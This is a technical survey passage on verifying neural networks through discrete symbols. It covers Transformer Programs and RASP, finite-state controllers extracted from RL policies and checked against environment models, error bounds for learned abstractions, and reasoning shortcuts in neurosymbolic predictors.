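To let people state specifications in terms of a network's symbols, one could train the symbols to match human words. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, 2026) found that this can ruin the symbols. In a small simulated world, an encoder turned views of objects into features, and a bottleneck turned the features into one of 64 symbols. A script named the objects with 70% accuracy, and Fang trained the bottleneck on this feedback using the Gumbel-softmax method.

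In four of five runs, the bottleneck ended up using about two of its 64 symbols. Fang then tried five standard remedies, such as a higher temperature and a reward for variety. Most of these kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but the network named at most 9.4% of the objects correctly, compared with 2.8% for guessing.

Fang got the system to work by preventing feedback from changing the symbols. Fang fixed the bottleneck at random values and used a separate table to count how often each symbol occurred with each name. Since several kinds of object could share a symbol, the system also split symbols that occurred with conflicting names. With 36 objects, it named 97.2% correctly, compared with 22.2% without splitting.

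Fang concludes that gradients from language cannot enter a discrete layer without causing one of these failures. That conclusion is too general to rest on one small world, one scripted teacher and one training method. Tamkin and colleagues trained their codebooks on text prediction, and the codes stayed varied. Their method differed in that it started from a network that already worked, used a different gradient estimate and added a loss term that kept the codes close to the activations. Any of these might explain the different result.

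Fang's solution also gives up something a verifier would want. The table of names is like the node labels in a connectionist's diagram, because deleting it would not change how the system forms its symbols.

### RASP and Transformer Programs

The stricter approach builds on RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. Its instructions correspond to the components of a transformer. "Select" marks pairs of positions in a sequence that meet a condition, "aggregate" collects values from the marked positions, and other instructions work on each position separately.

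Suppose we want to reverse "abc", with a start marker at position 0, the letters at positions 1 to 3 and an end marker at position 4. The program selects the end marker and collects its position, 4. At each letter, it subtracts the letter's position from 4, which gives 3, 2 and 1. It then selects the position matching each result and collects the letter there, so the output is "cba".

Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Turning weights into a program is harder because an ordinary transformer mixes its variables. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen therefore changed the transformer so that anything it learned would already have the form of a program.

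In their design, each component writes a new named variable into its own slot, rather than adding its output to the others', and reads only the variables selected for it in training. A categorical attention head has a table that maps each value of its starting variable to one value to look for. The head finds the nearest position with that value and copies a variable from there. Other heads count matching positions. A feed-forward block is a lookup table with two inputs, so if each input has eight possible values, the table has 64 rows. Training starts with soft versions of all these choices and gradually hardens them with the Gumbel-softmax method. A fixed procedure then writes each component out as Python code.

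One learned program uses two layers to output the number that followed the input's last letter when that letter appeared earlier. For the input "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The first head copies the preceding token into each position, so the position of the 1 also stores "a". At the final "a", the second head selects the position where the first head stored "a" and copies the 1 from it. The program made no mistakes on the test set.

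Friedman and colleagues also trained programs for seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks.

| Task | Tokens correct | Lines of Python | Lines after automatic pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the different tokens that occur equally often | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
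| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

The programs were much less accurate on longer inputs. When Friedman and colleagues allowed 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, ordinary transformers also became less accurate, but in the hardest case they outperformed the programs by more than 50 percentage points.

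Training seems to cause much of this gap. The short program for reversing strings fits the network's design and works at any length. But when Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer network on strings of up to 16 tokens, it got only about 24% of the tokens right. When they set the attention heads and the feed-forward block's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%.

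The programs lost little or no accuracy on some tasks with real text. They sorted news sentences into four topics with 90.8% accuracy, against 91.7% for an ordinary transformer, and did better than the transformer at finding names of people and places. These tasks may not require much composition, since a method that ignores word order got 89.6% on the news sentences.

### Readable lines in an unreadable program

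The hand-written program for reversing a string has three statements, while the learned one has 713 lines after pruning, including library functions, and does not work for strings of every length. Friedman and colleagues also found many partial heuristics in a sorting program of about 300 lines. One attention head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions. Attending to a 1 makes the program more likely to put a 1 near the start of its output. This rule is easy to follow, but it is hard to say why all the rules together sort a list.

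The variables in a learned Transformer program are hard to combine because the last step is not discrete. Each variable adds a real-valued score to each possible answer, and the program outputs the answer with the highest total. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) traces a mistake to this step. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a program that lists tokens by frequency should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. One of its heads had correctly counted four 4s. Without that head, the scores for second place were 15.9 for the token 3 and 15.8 for the token 4. The head's correct count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program put 4 in second place.

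Someone who checked that head would find nothing wrong with it. The variables in a Transformer Program have the separate slots that Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments require, but the decision depends on a final sum over many of them, so the computation is distributed even though it operates on symbols.

Lee and colleagues also found that scoring tokens individually hides many failures. Their best program for listing tokens by frequency got 82.9% of the tokens right but only 16.5% of the complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. A better mix of number lengths in the training examples, along with other changes, raised the share of complete addition answers that were correct to 76.3%.

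### Discrete wiring with continuous numbers

In *Weights to Code* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues set out to recover shorter programs. Their Discrete Transformer stores a list of ordinary numbers for each token. Each component appends one number to the list, so later numbers don't overwrite or mix with earlier ones.

An attention head uses two of these numbers, and the distance between tokens, to choose a single position, then copies a number from there unchanged. All the arithmetic happens in operators, tiny networks that read two numbers from the list and return one. The output is a weighted sum of the list. During training, a temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, which turns each soft choice of what to read into a choice of one number. The error mostly falls first, and these choices settle a little later.

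Zhang and colleagues then convert the parts one by one. They run the network on validation data and check whether each attention head fits one of two patterns, copying from a fixed distance back or copying the largest or smallest recent value. They record each operator's inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They discard numbers with very small output weights and substitute the formulas into one another until the remaining formulas use only the input.

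One task is to report whether the current bit $x$ differs from the previous bit $y$. In the network they show, a head fetches $y$ and an operator computes

$$v = 3.57(x - 0.41)(y - 0.41) - 0.61.$$

The output is $-0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y$, which is almost exactly $x + y - 2xy$. This is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. But the intermediate value $v$ is −0.01 for two zeros, 0.63 for two ones and −1.47 for different bits, and these numbers mean little until the output weights combine them with the bits. Training makes the Discrete Transformer's wiring discrete, which lets Zhang and colleagues analyse the operators separately, but the model's internal states are not restricted to a finite set.

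Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer with MIPS, a method for recurrent networks that Eric Michaud and colleagues published in 2024. MIPS approximates a trained network's hidden states with integers, then searches for formulas. Of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS solved 21 perfectly and the Discrete Transformer 20. Neither perfectly solved dividing by three, modelling a magnetic force or checking brackets, and the Discrete Transformer also made a few mistakes when adding binary numbers. It came close to the correct values on five physics and averaging tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues left out MIPS tasks whose rules their formulas could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

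Their programs are much shorter than those of Friedman and colleagues, but the tasks are simpler and program length still depends on network size. For comparing two bits, a program from a four-layer network had 85 lines, and a penalty on the output weights reduced this to 42.

Training may not combine simple operators into a solution, even when one exists. A two-layer network with two-input operators could compute the parity of three bits by comparing two of them and then comparing the result with the third. Training did not find this solution, and the network performed well only when each operator could take three inputs.

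### Proving that a program is right

In a Transformer Program, every line of Python comes directly from a component of the network, so a proof about the program is also a proof about the network once the network's choices have hardened. Before then, the two can behave very differently. Lee and colleagues tested an addition network partway through training, when its choices were still soft, and it got 90.5% of the answers right, while the program they extracted from it got 14.2%.

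They also tested the claim that such programs can be verified. One program, which counts how often each token occurs, answered every test example correctly. They then translated the program and its specification into logic and had a solver search for an input on which the program fails. The solver found one, a sequence of seven copies of the token 4, for which the program answered six instead of seven.

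Reading the code explained this mistake. The program had counted seven correctly but had no output label for it, because none of its training examples needed that answer. A similar network failed on 42 inputs, and a missing label cannot explain all of them, because the answer to some was six, which did have a label.

Lee and colleagues then trained five networks with more examples of high counts and ran each on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven tokens from a vocabulary of six. None made a mistake, which proves that they are correct for those inputs, but only by checking every case. A person who understands the idea of counting matches can see that it works for sequences of any length. The learned program, however, has a separate branch for each token and a separate label for each answer, so it would fail on eight copies of a token.

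A program fitted to samples also needs a proof that the network follows it. The formula for comparing two bits is easy to check because there are only four cases, but that check does not show that Zhang and colleagues' network follows the formula. Their sequences have ten bits, so one could run the network on all 1,024 of them. The inputs for the physics tasks are continuous, so they cannot all be tested, and a small average error on test data does not limit how wrong the program may be elsewhere.

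An ordinary transformer can have an exactly equivalent program, but that program may be far too long to read. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, proved that a transformer of the GPT-2 type has an equivalent program in a version of RASP if a step that rescales its vectors is linear. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this program has 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which count the characters and pick the most common one. The proof covers only the long program, because Huang and colleagues accept a pruned program if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs.

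In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) prove that readable descriptions match their networks. The networks learn relations in family trees and graphs, such as who has a father, and their internal states are binary between steps. A program extracts a formula by tracking the range of values the network can produce in each case. For one network, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. An output of at least zero means yes, so the network correctly identifies who has a father in every case. A second check proves that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one. Together the two proofs cover families and graphs of any size, assuming exact arithmetic.

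On ten main tasks, 74 of 100 networks passed both checks. Tests alone would have been misleading for some of the others. On the task of recognising sisters, six of ten networks made no errors on the validation and test data, but only one passed both checks. The checks found counterexamples for three of the ten and were inconclusive for the remaining six.

These proofs can also build on one another. To learn which points in a graph are within six steps of each other, a network received two relations that earlier networks had learned, one for points within two steps and one for points within four. The network combined them correctly in two of ten attempts, and the proof used the formulas already established for the two relations. Hara and Watanabe decided in advance which relations each task should reuse, rather than leaving training to discover them, and wrote the formula that each network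 was supposed to match.

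## Agents whose discretised states have been model-checked

Unlike the networks that Hara and Watanabe verified, which give one answer, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, so a bad decision may only cause harm many steps later. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of single decisions from checks of whole runs. Tools for single decisions are more mature and can prove, for example, that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. But a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, can pass such a check at every step and still cause a collision, because small errors add up.

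Proving a property of an agent's whole runs requires a model of the environment as well as a description of the agent, and the two together are often too large to check. Discretising the agent's memory can make its description very small. Researchers have reduced trained networks to machines with a handful of memory states and then model-checked the result.

### From a game-playing network to a state machine

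An agent that needs memory often uses a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each time step to the next. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus discretised this memory after training. They ran the trained agent, collected its hidden states and trained an autoencoder on them. The encoder compresses a hidden state into, say, 64 units, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder reconstructs the hidden state from them. They trained a second autoencoder on the features that the network extracts from the screen.

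Koul and colleagues then inserted both autoencoders into the network, a method they call quantised bottleneck insertion. All memory and everything the network sees now pass through the three-valued units. Information cannot bypass these units, as it can the codebooks in Tamkin and colleagues' Wikipedia model. The next memory code depends only on the current one and the code for the current screen. If the agent played worse afterwards, they trained it further to match the original network's action probabilities. They also tried to train such discrete networks from scratch on Atari video games, without success.

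64 three-valued units have far too many combinations to list, but only about 380 occurred when the agent played Pong. Koul and colleagues recorded every transition in a table, which defines a Moore machine. This machine has a finite set of states, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each observation. A standard algorithm then minimised the machine by merging states wherever this left the recorded behaviour unchanged. The ranges below cover four bottleneck sizes.

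| Game | Original score | Score with discrete memory | States recorded | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The original network did this, but the discretised one waited until the game timed out. That moment is rare, so the autoencoders were trained on few examples of it and reconstructed it badly. This kind of failure is a problem for safety because dangerous situations are often rare too.

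Koul and colleagues also tested the method on seven simple languages of binary strings, for which the smallest correct machines are known. With 16 units in the bottleneck, they recovered the known machine for six of the seven. With eight units, they got a 115-state machine for a language that needs only four states, and it was also less accurate. They left the formal analysis of the machines to future work.

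### Small machines that mislead their readers

The minimised Pong machine looks easy to understand. A given observation always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent reacts only to what it sees at that moment and needs no memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that such readings can be wrong. They counted the decision points in the machines before minimisation, that is, the states from which the next state depends on the observation. One machine for Boxing had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it went through a fixed sequence of moves. Its minimised version had 19 states, all of them decision points, which made the policy look as if it responded to its opponent.

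For example, suppose an agent always plays "up", "up", "down" while the screen shows frames 1, 2 and 3. The recorded machine has three states, A, B and C. It moves from A to B on frame 2 and from B to C on frame 3. A and B both play "up", and their recorded transitions do not conflict because frame 3 never appeared in state A, so the algorithm can merge them into one state that stays put on frame 2 and moves to C on frame 3. The merged machine appears to wait for frame 3 before playing "down", although the agent was only following a fixed sequence.

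Some of the unminimised machines did have decision points, so Danesh and colleagues removed their branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score did not fall. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. One Pong agent chose between loops at the start of each round based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. It could have won both kinds of round with the same loop.

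These games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves worked every time. When chance played a part, observations mattered. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two decision points remained, which followed a sensible rule based on the pole's speed and angle. A machine for Lunar Lander kept 184 of its 195 decision points and had 1,387 states, too many for a concise description. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different runs visited mostly different states, and the method did not produce machines that were easy to analyse.

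A model checker would find no error in the minimised Boxing machine, because the machine reproduces every recorded run. But the machine may wrongly predict what the agent would do in situations outside those runs. The recorded table has no entries for these situations, and minimisation may have added behaviour that the network never had.

### Checking a controller against a known environment

Checking whether an agent will crash requires a model of its environment as well as a state machine for the agent. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) combined the two in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. The environment model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), lists the possible states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and what the agent observes in each state. Several states may look the same to the agent, which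 is why it needs memory. The paper's specifications are in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states, such as "avoid every obstacle until you reach the target".

In an example modelled on theirs, a robot starts in room 1 and must reach the exit with a probability of at least 0.9. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 all look blue to it. Going up from room 1 leads to the exit, room 2 or room 3, each with probability 1/3, and going down leads into a pit. In rooms 2 and 3, going down leads to the exit and going up leads into the pit.

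Suppose the extracted controller has a single memory state and always goes up. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the probabilities of reaching the exit from the three rooms. The model checker solves

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_3, \qquad x_2 = x_3 = 0,$$

which gives $x_1 = 1/3$. The controller fails, and the checker returns the states where it goes wrong as a counterexample. Choosing at random does not help much. The best such controller goes up three times out of four and reaches the exit with probability 0.375.

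The specification may fail because the controller has too little memory or because the network has not learned what to do. To find out which, Carr and colleagues measure how random the controller's choices are in the states from the counterexample. If it picks among the actions almost evenly, they assume that the network is guessing and retrain it on new runs, generated from those states by a policy that can see the true state. If the choices are definite, as in this example, they give the controller more memory. With two memory states, the robot can go up in the first, switch to the second and then go down. Now $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 when the robot enters those rooms, so $x_1 = 1$ and the specification holds.

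The largest test was a navigation problem with 160,000 states. The extracted controller had nine memory states, and the model checker PRISM computed a 0.98 probability that it would reach the target without hitting an obstacle. A conventional solver ran out of memory on much smaller versions. On small mazes and grids, where another solver could find near-optimal answers, the controllers' expected costs were 0.7% to 10% higher than that solver's.

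Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to models with up to 520,000 states in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the quantised bottleneck, partly because the number of combinations of three-valued units grows quickly. They recorded the original network's behaviour and trained a second network to imitate it. The second network's memory is a choice from a short list of states, learned with the Gumbel-softmax method. They then made this choice strictly discrete and ran the network on every combination of memory state and observation. This produced a complete table, without the gaps of a table built from recorded transitions.

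In the three largest models, the controllers had three memory states each. The scores are probabilities of reaching the goal, averaged over ten training runs with the extremes left out:

| Task | States in the environment model | Original network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) | Controller from a leading solver (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
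| Evasion | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The verified figure for the drone is precise, but it means the drone fails 42% of the time. The solver also did better on one smaller task. When Hudák and colleagues looked for a single controller that would cope with the worst of up to 12,000 variants of an environment, extraction sometimes lost much more performance. In one of these tasks, the second network matched the original when given continuous memory, so the loss there came from the limit on memory.

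These are the best examples so far of discretised internals leading to a formal check, but their codes have no compositional structure. Each memory state is an atomic label, and the model checker works through every combination of a label and an environment state. The drone task has at most about 1.6 million such combinations. Nobody has to work out what the labels mean, because the specification refers to exits and obstacles, which people defined when they wrote the environment model. The proof succeeds because the agent needs so little memory and because people supplied the grounded symbols.

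### Learning the environment model as well

Outside benchmarks, a model of the environment may not be available. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) shows how to learn a discrete model from the agent's experience and estimate its error. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improves the training method, which had often collapsed into using very few codes.

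An encoder $\phi$ turns each real state into a short string of bits called a latent state. For CartPole the strings have nine bits, so there are 512 latent states. The method also learns the rewards and the probability that each action leads from one latent state to another. It trains a new policy, which Delgrange and colleagues call the distilled policy, to imitate the original agent using only the bits as input. Some of the bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe", which the system copies from the environment instead of learning. This ensures that "unsafe" means the same in the latent model as outside it, provided that something can reliably detect unsafe states.

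Ideally, each real state would be bisimilar to its latent state. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if each action has the same probability of leading from either state to any given group of bisimilar states. For example, two identical empty rooms with identical surroundings are bisimilar, and a robot placed in one could never work out which it was in, whatever it did.

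A learned model will rarely match this exactly, so the method bounds the difference. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of eventually reaching some labelled state, such as a crash, after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This probability is discounted, so an event $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. Let $\bar{Q}$ be the same quantity in the latent model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}(\phi(s),a)\bigr| \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

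$L_P$ measures how far, on average, the latent model's predictions of the next latent state are from the truth. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ accounts for small errors that can occur at every step and add up. A similar bound for rewards has an extra term for the model's error in predicting them.

Nobody knows $L_P$ exactly, so this is where the probabilistic part comes in. The agent runs for a while and records how much probability the latent model gave to each latent state that actually came next. One minus the average of these is an estimate of an upper bound on $L_P$. Delgrange and colleagues proved that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value of that upper bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

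$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

steps. For an accuracy of 0.01 with 95% confidence, about 22,000 steps are enough. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value bound multiplies that small uncertainty by 99, which turns 0.01 into 0.99.

The 2023 experiments used five standard control tasks with $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column applies the formula to the measured values of $L_P$:

| Environment | Latent states | Discounted failure probability in the latent model | Measured bound on $L_P$ | Resulting bound on the average error |
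|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.400 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.382 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.649 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.131 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.540 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds rule out nothing. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05, $L_P$ would have to be about 0.0005, hundreds of times smaller than the best value in the table. A smaller $\gamma$ would tighten the bound, but only by ignoring most of what happens later.

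The models may be much better than the bounds suggest. For a perfect model of a coin toss, this method would estimate $L_P$ as 0.5 instead of its true value of zero, because the model gives each outcome a probability of only 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the rewards that the distilled policy earned from the starting state with the latent model's predictions. The differences ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.33 for Pendulum. If rewards are scaled as their theory assumes, discounted totals can range from −50 to 50, so these differences are encouraging, but test results don't guarantee anything about failures.

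The bound is also an average over the states that the distilled policy usually visits. For individual states, the theory gives a weaker bound that grows as the state becomes rarer. If the agent almost never enters a certain corridor, the model's errors there add almost nothing to $L_P$, however large they are.

### What each guarantee covers

A claim that an agent "has been verified" could be about the extracted machine, the network it came from or the agent's behaviour in the real world.

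| Work | Extracted or distilled policy | Original network | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues | Tested, not proved | Similar scores in four of six games | Not covered |
| Carr and colleagues; Hudák and colleagues | Proved for the given environment model | Not covered | Covered only if the model is right |
| Delgrange and colleagues | Proved for the latent model | Not covered | Bound on the average error, with a chosen confidence |

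None of these methods proves anything about the original network. Carr, Hudák and their colleagues intend the extracted controller to replace the network, in which case the proof applies to the policy in use. The network then serves only as a way to find a good controller, and how it reached its own decisions no longer matters. This works when the controller performs about as well as the network. In Breakout, discretisation cut the score from 773 to at most 423, so an operator would be tempted to keep using the original network, which the proof doesn't cover.

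Differences between a model and the real system were a problem for verification before neural networks. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) says that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". It describes a self-driving car with a path planner, a steering controller that turned the wheels slowly at low speed, and a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle. Each component made sense by itself. On a sharp turn, however, the slow steering made the car stray, the safety system braked, and the lower speed limited the steering even further, so the car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection. Checking a model without the steering limit would not have revealed this problem.

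*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes to narrow this gap by verifying agents while they learn. The agent would keep updating its world model, a discrete abstraction of that model and an estimate of the abstraction's error. A model checker would reject policy changes that it could not certify. Delgrange acknowledges that current error estimates are conservative and often assume that the agent keeps visiting the same states. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the route is safe, but forklifts drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

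For unfamiliar surroundings, Delgrange suggests having a language model write the world model as a program in PRISM's language. The model checker would test the program against the specification, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise it. Its variables could have readable names and separate parts, unlike the bit strings and memory states of the earlier systems. This is still a research agenda, and the language model could write a program that satisfies the specification but omits something in the real surroundings, such as forklifts.

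## Neurosymbolic systems that satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts

Carr, Hudák and their colleagues could write specifications about exits and obstacles because people had defined those symbols in the environment model. A car's camera supplies only pixels, so a neurosymbolic predictor first uses a neural network to map each image to a few named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". Fixed logical rules then map the concepts to a decision. Because people write the rules, the symbolic half has compositional structure from the start and a solver can check it. Researchers can therefore study grounding separately.

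### Learning concepts from decisions

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. For one image, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. DeepProbLog, a widely studied neurosymbolic system, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to each decision:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in S_y} p(c \mid x).$$

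Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is a decision and $S_y$ is the set of combinations for which the rules give $y$. If the system treats the concepts as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It therefore gives "go" a probability of 0.08 and "stop" a probability of 0.92.

Training makes the network more likely to produce the correct decisions, which are usually the only things labelled because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. When the correct decision is "stop", training equally rewards any combination of concepts that leads to stopping. The network can therefore learn to output "red light" for pedestrians and still make every decision correctly. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the decisions are accurate and comply with the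 rules but the network has grounded the concepts incorrectly.

### Twenty-seven readings of one rule

There are four kinds of scene, and for each one the network can output any combination of concepts that gives the right decision.

| Scene | Decision | Concepts the network may output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
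| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |

A reading here is a table that assigns one output to each kind of scene. Of the possible readings, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 keep every decision correct, but only one is intended. Collecting more images would not help, because the training data already includes every kind of scene.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula. If the training data covers every combination and the network can learn any mapping, the number of readings is

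$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|},$$

where $|S_y|$ is the number of combinations that lead to decision $y$. For the driving rule this is $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$. For a rule that outputs whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, it is $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$. The formula gives 1 only if every decision follows from a single combination, which is rare, since the point of most rules is to treat different situations alike.

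Gaps in the data add more readings. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, the network may output any of the four combinations for that scene, including "neither", and the count rises to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

The count falls sharply if the network must extract each concept from its own part of the image. Suppose the "pedestrian" output depends only on the road and the "red light" output only on the traffic light. When the road is empty and the light is green, the car must go, so both outputs have to be off. When a pedestrian appears and the light stays green, the car must stop, but the "red light" output can't change, so the "pedestrian" output has to turn on. By the same argument, the "red light" output has to turn on for a red light, which leaves only the intended reading.

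### Valid proofs about the wrong thing

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes reusing the car's concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Only 4 of the 27 readings give the right decision in every emergency. With 15, the ambulance would fail to stop for a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. With the other 8, it would only stop unnecessarily at some red lights.

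An engineer might want to prove that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians. The new rule requires it to stop whenever the concept "pedestrian" is on, so the proof takes one line and is valid for all 27 readings. But if the network outputs only "red light" for a pedestrian, the ambulance drives on in an emergency. Road tests under the old rule would not have revealed the problem, because the car also stopped for red lights.

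Including the neural network in the proof doesn't necessarily help. In neurosymbolic verification, engineers translate the network and its specification into logic. The specification refers to high-level concepts, such as "pedestrian", that a second trained network defines. If that second network's "pedestrian" output responds to red lights instead, a proof that the car stops for pedestrians shows only that it stops at red lights.

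The network may also miss a pedestrian altogether, leaving a gap like the missing forklifts in the warehouse robot's world model. For such cases, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends continuing physical tests wherever nobody can prove the grounding, and using monitors to check when the symbolic description can be trusted.

### What decisions can teach about concepts

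The 27 readings all achieve the lowest possible training error, so the training signal doesn't favour the intended one. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Marconato and colleagues present a general theorem that this happens, even with unlimited data, whenever different concepts can lead to the same decision under the rules and the network is flexible enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that ordinary gradient training cannot escape a shortcut once the network has learned one, because no error remains to correct.

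A low error on decisions doesn't limit the error on concepts either. Suppose an image shows only a pedestrian, and the network gives a probability of 0.999 to "red light only" and 0.001 to "pedestrian only". Both lead to stopping, so the decision loss is zero, but the concept loss is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9. If "pedestrian only" had a probability of one in a million, the concept loss would be about 13.8, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for an unrestricted network, this can happen whenever some decision in the training data fits more than one combination of concepts.

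In DeepProbLog and similar systems, if each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines the decision, every optimal solution is a mixture of the readings we have been counting. So if only the intended reading remains, a network that reaches the optimum must have learned the right concepts.

Kaifu Wang and colleagues studied tasks in which one network processes several inputs separately, such as adding two handwritten digits. They found a condition under which a low error rate on the answers limits the error rate on the individual inputs. When all the inputs are the same, the rule must give a different answer for each possible value. Addition meets this condition because the sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are all different. Suppose the network mistakes a 3 for an 8 in a small share $q$ of images. If the images are independent, it will mistake two 3s for two 8s in about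 $q^2$ of pairs and output 16 instead of 6. A low error rate on sums therefore keeps $q$ low, but the bound is loose. It scales with the square root of the error rate on sums, so 1% on sums still allows roughly 10% on digits. With $k$ inputs, it scales with the $k$-th root. A rule that outputs whether two bits differ fails the condition because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will still always output the right answer.

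An engineer could also check a task for shortcuts before training. A shortcut is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has none is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also shows that checking only whether two concept values can be swapped can miss shortcuts, because exchanging three or more values in a cycle may still satisfy all the constraints.

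### Right decisions and wrong concepts in experiments

The theory shows only that shortcuts are possible. To see how often training produces them, Marconato and colleagues trained three neurosymbolic systems on every combination of inputs for two small tasks, and kept 30 nearly optimal models of each kind. On the three-bit task, all the models learned shortcuts. On the task of adding two digits, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss (which penalises outputs that break the rules) and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks (which use degrees of truth). When the models had to process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

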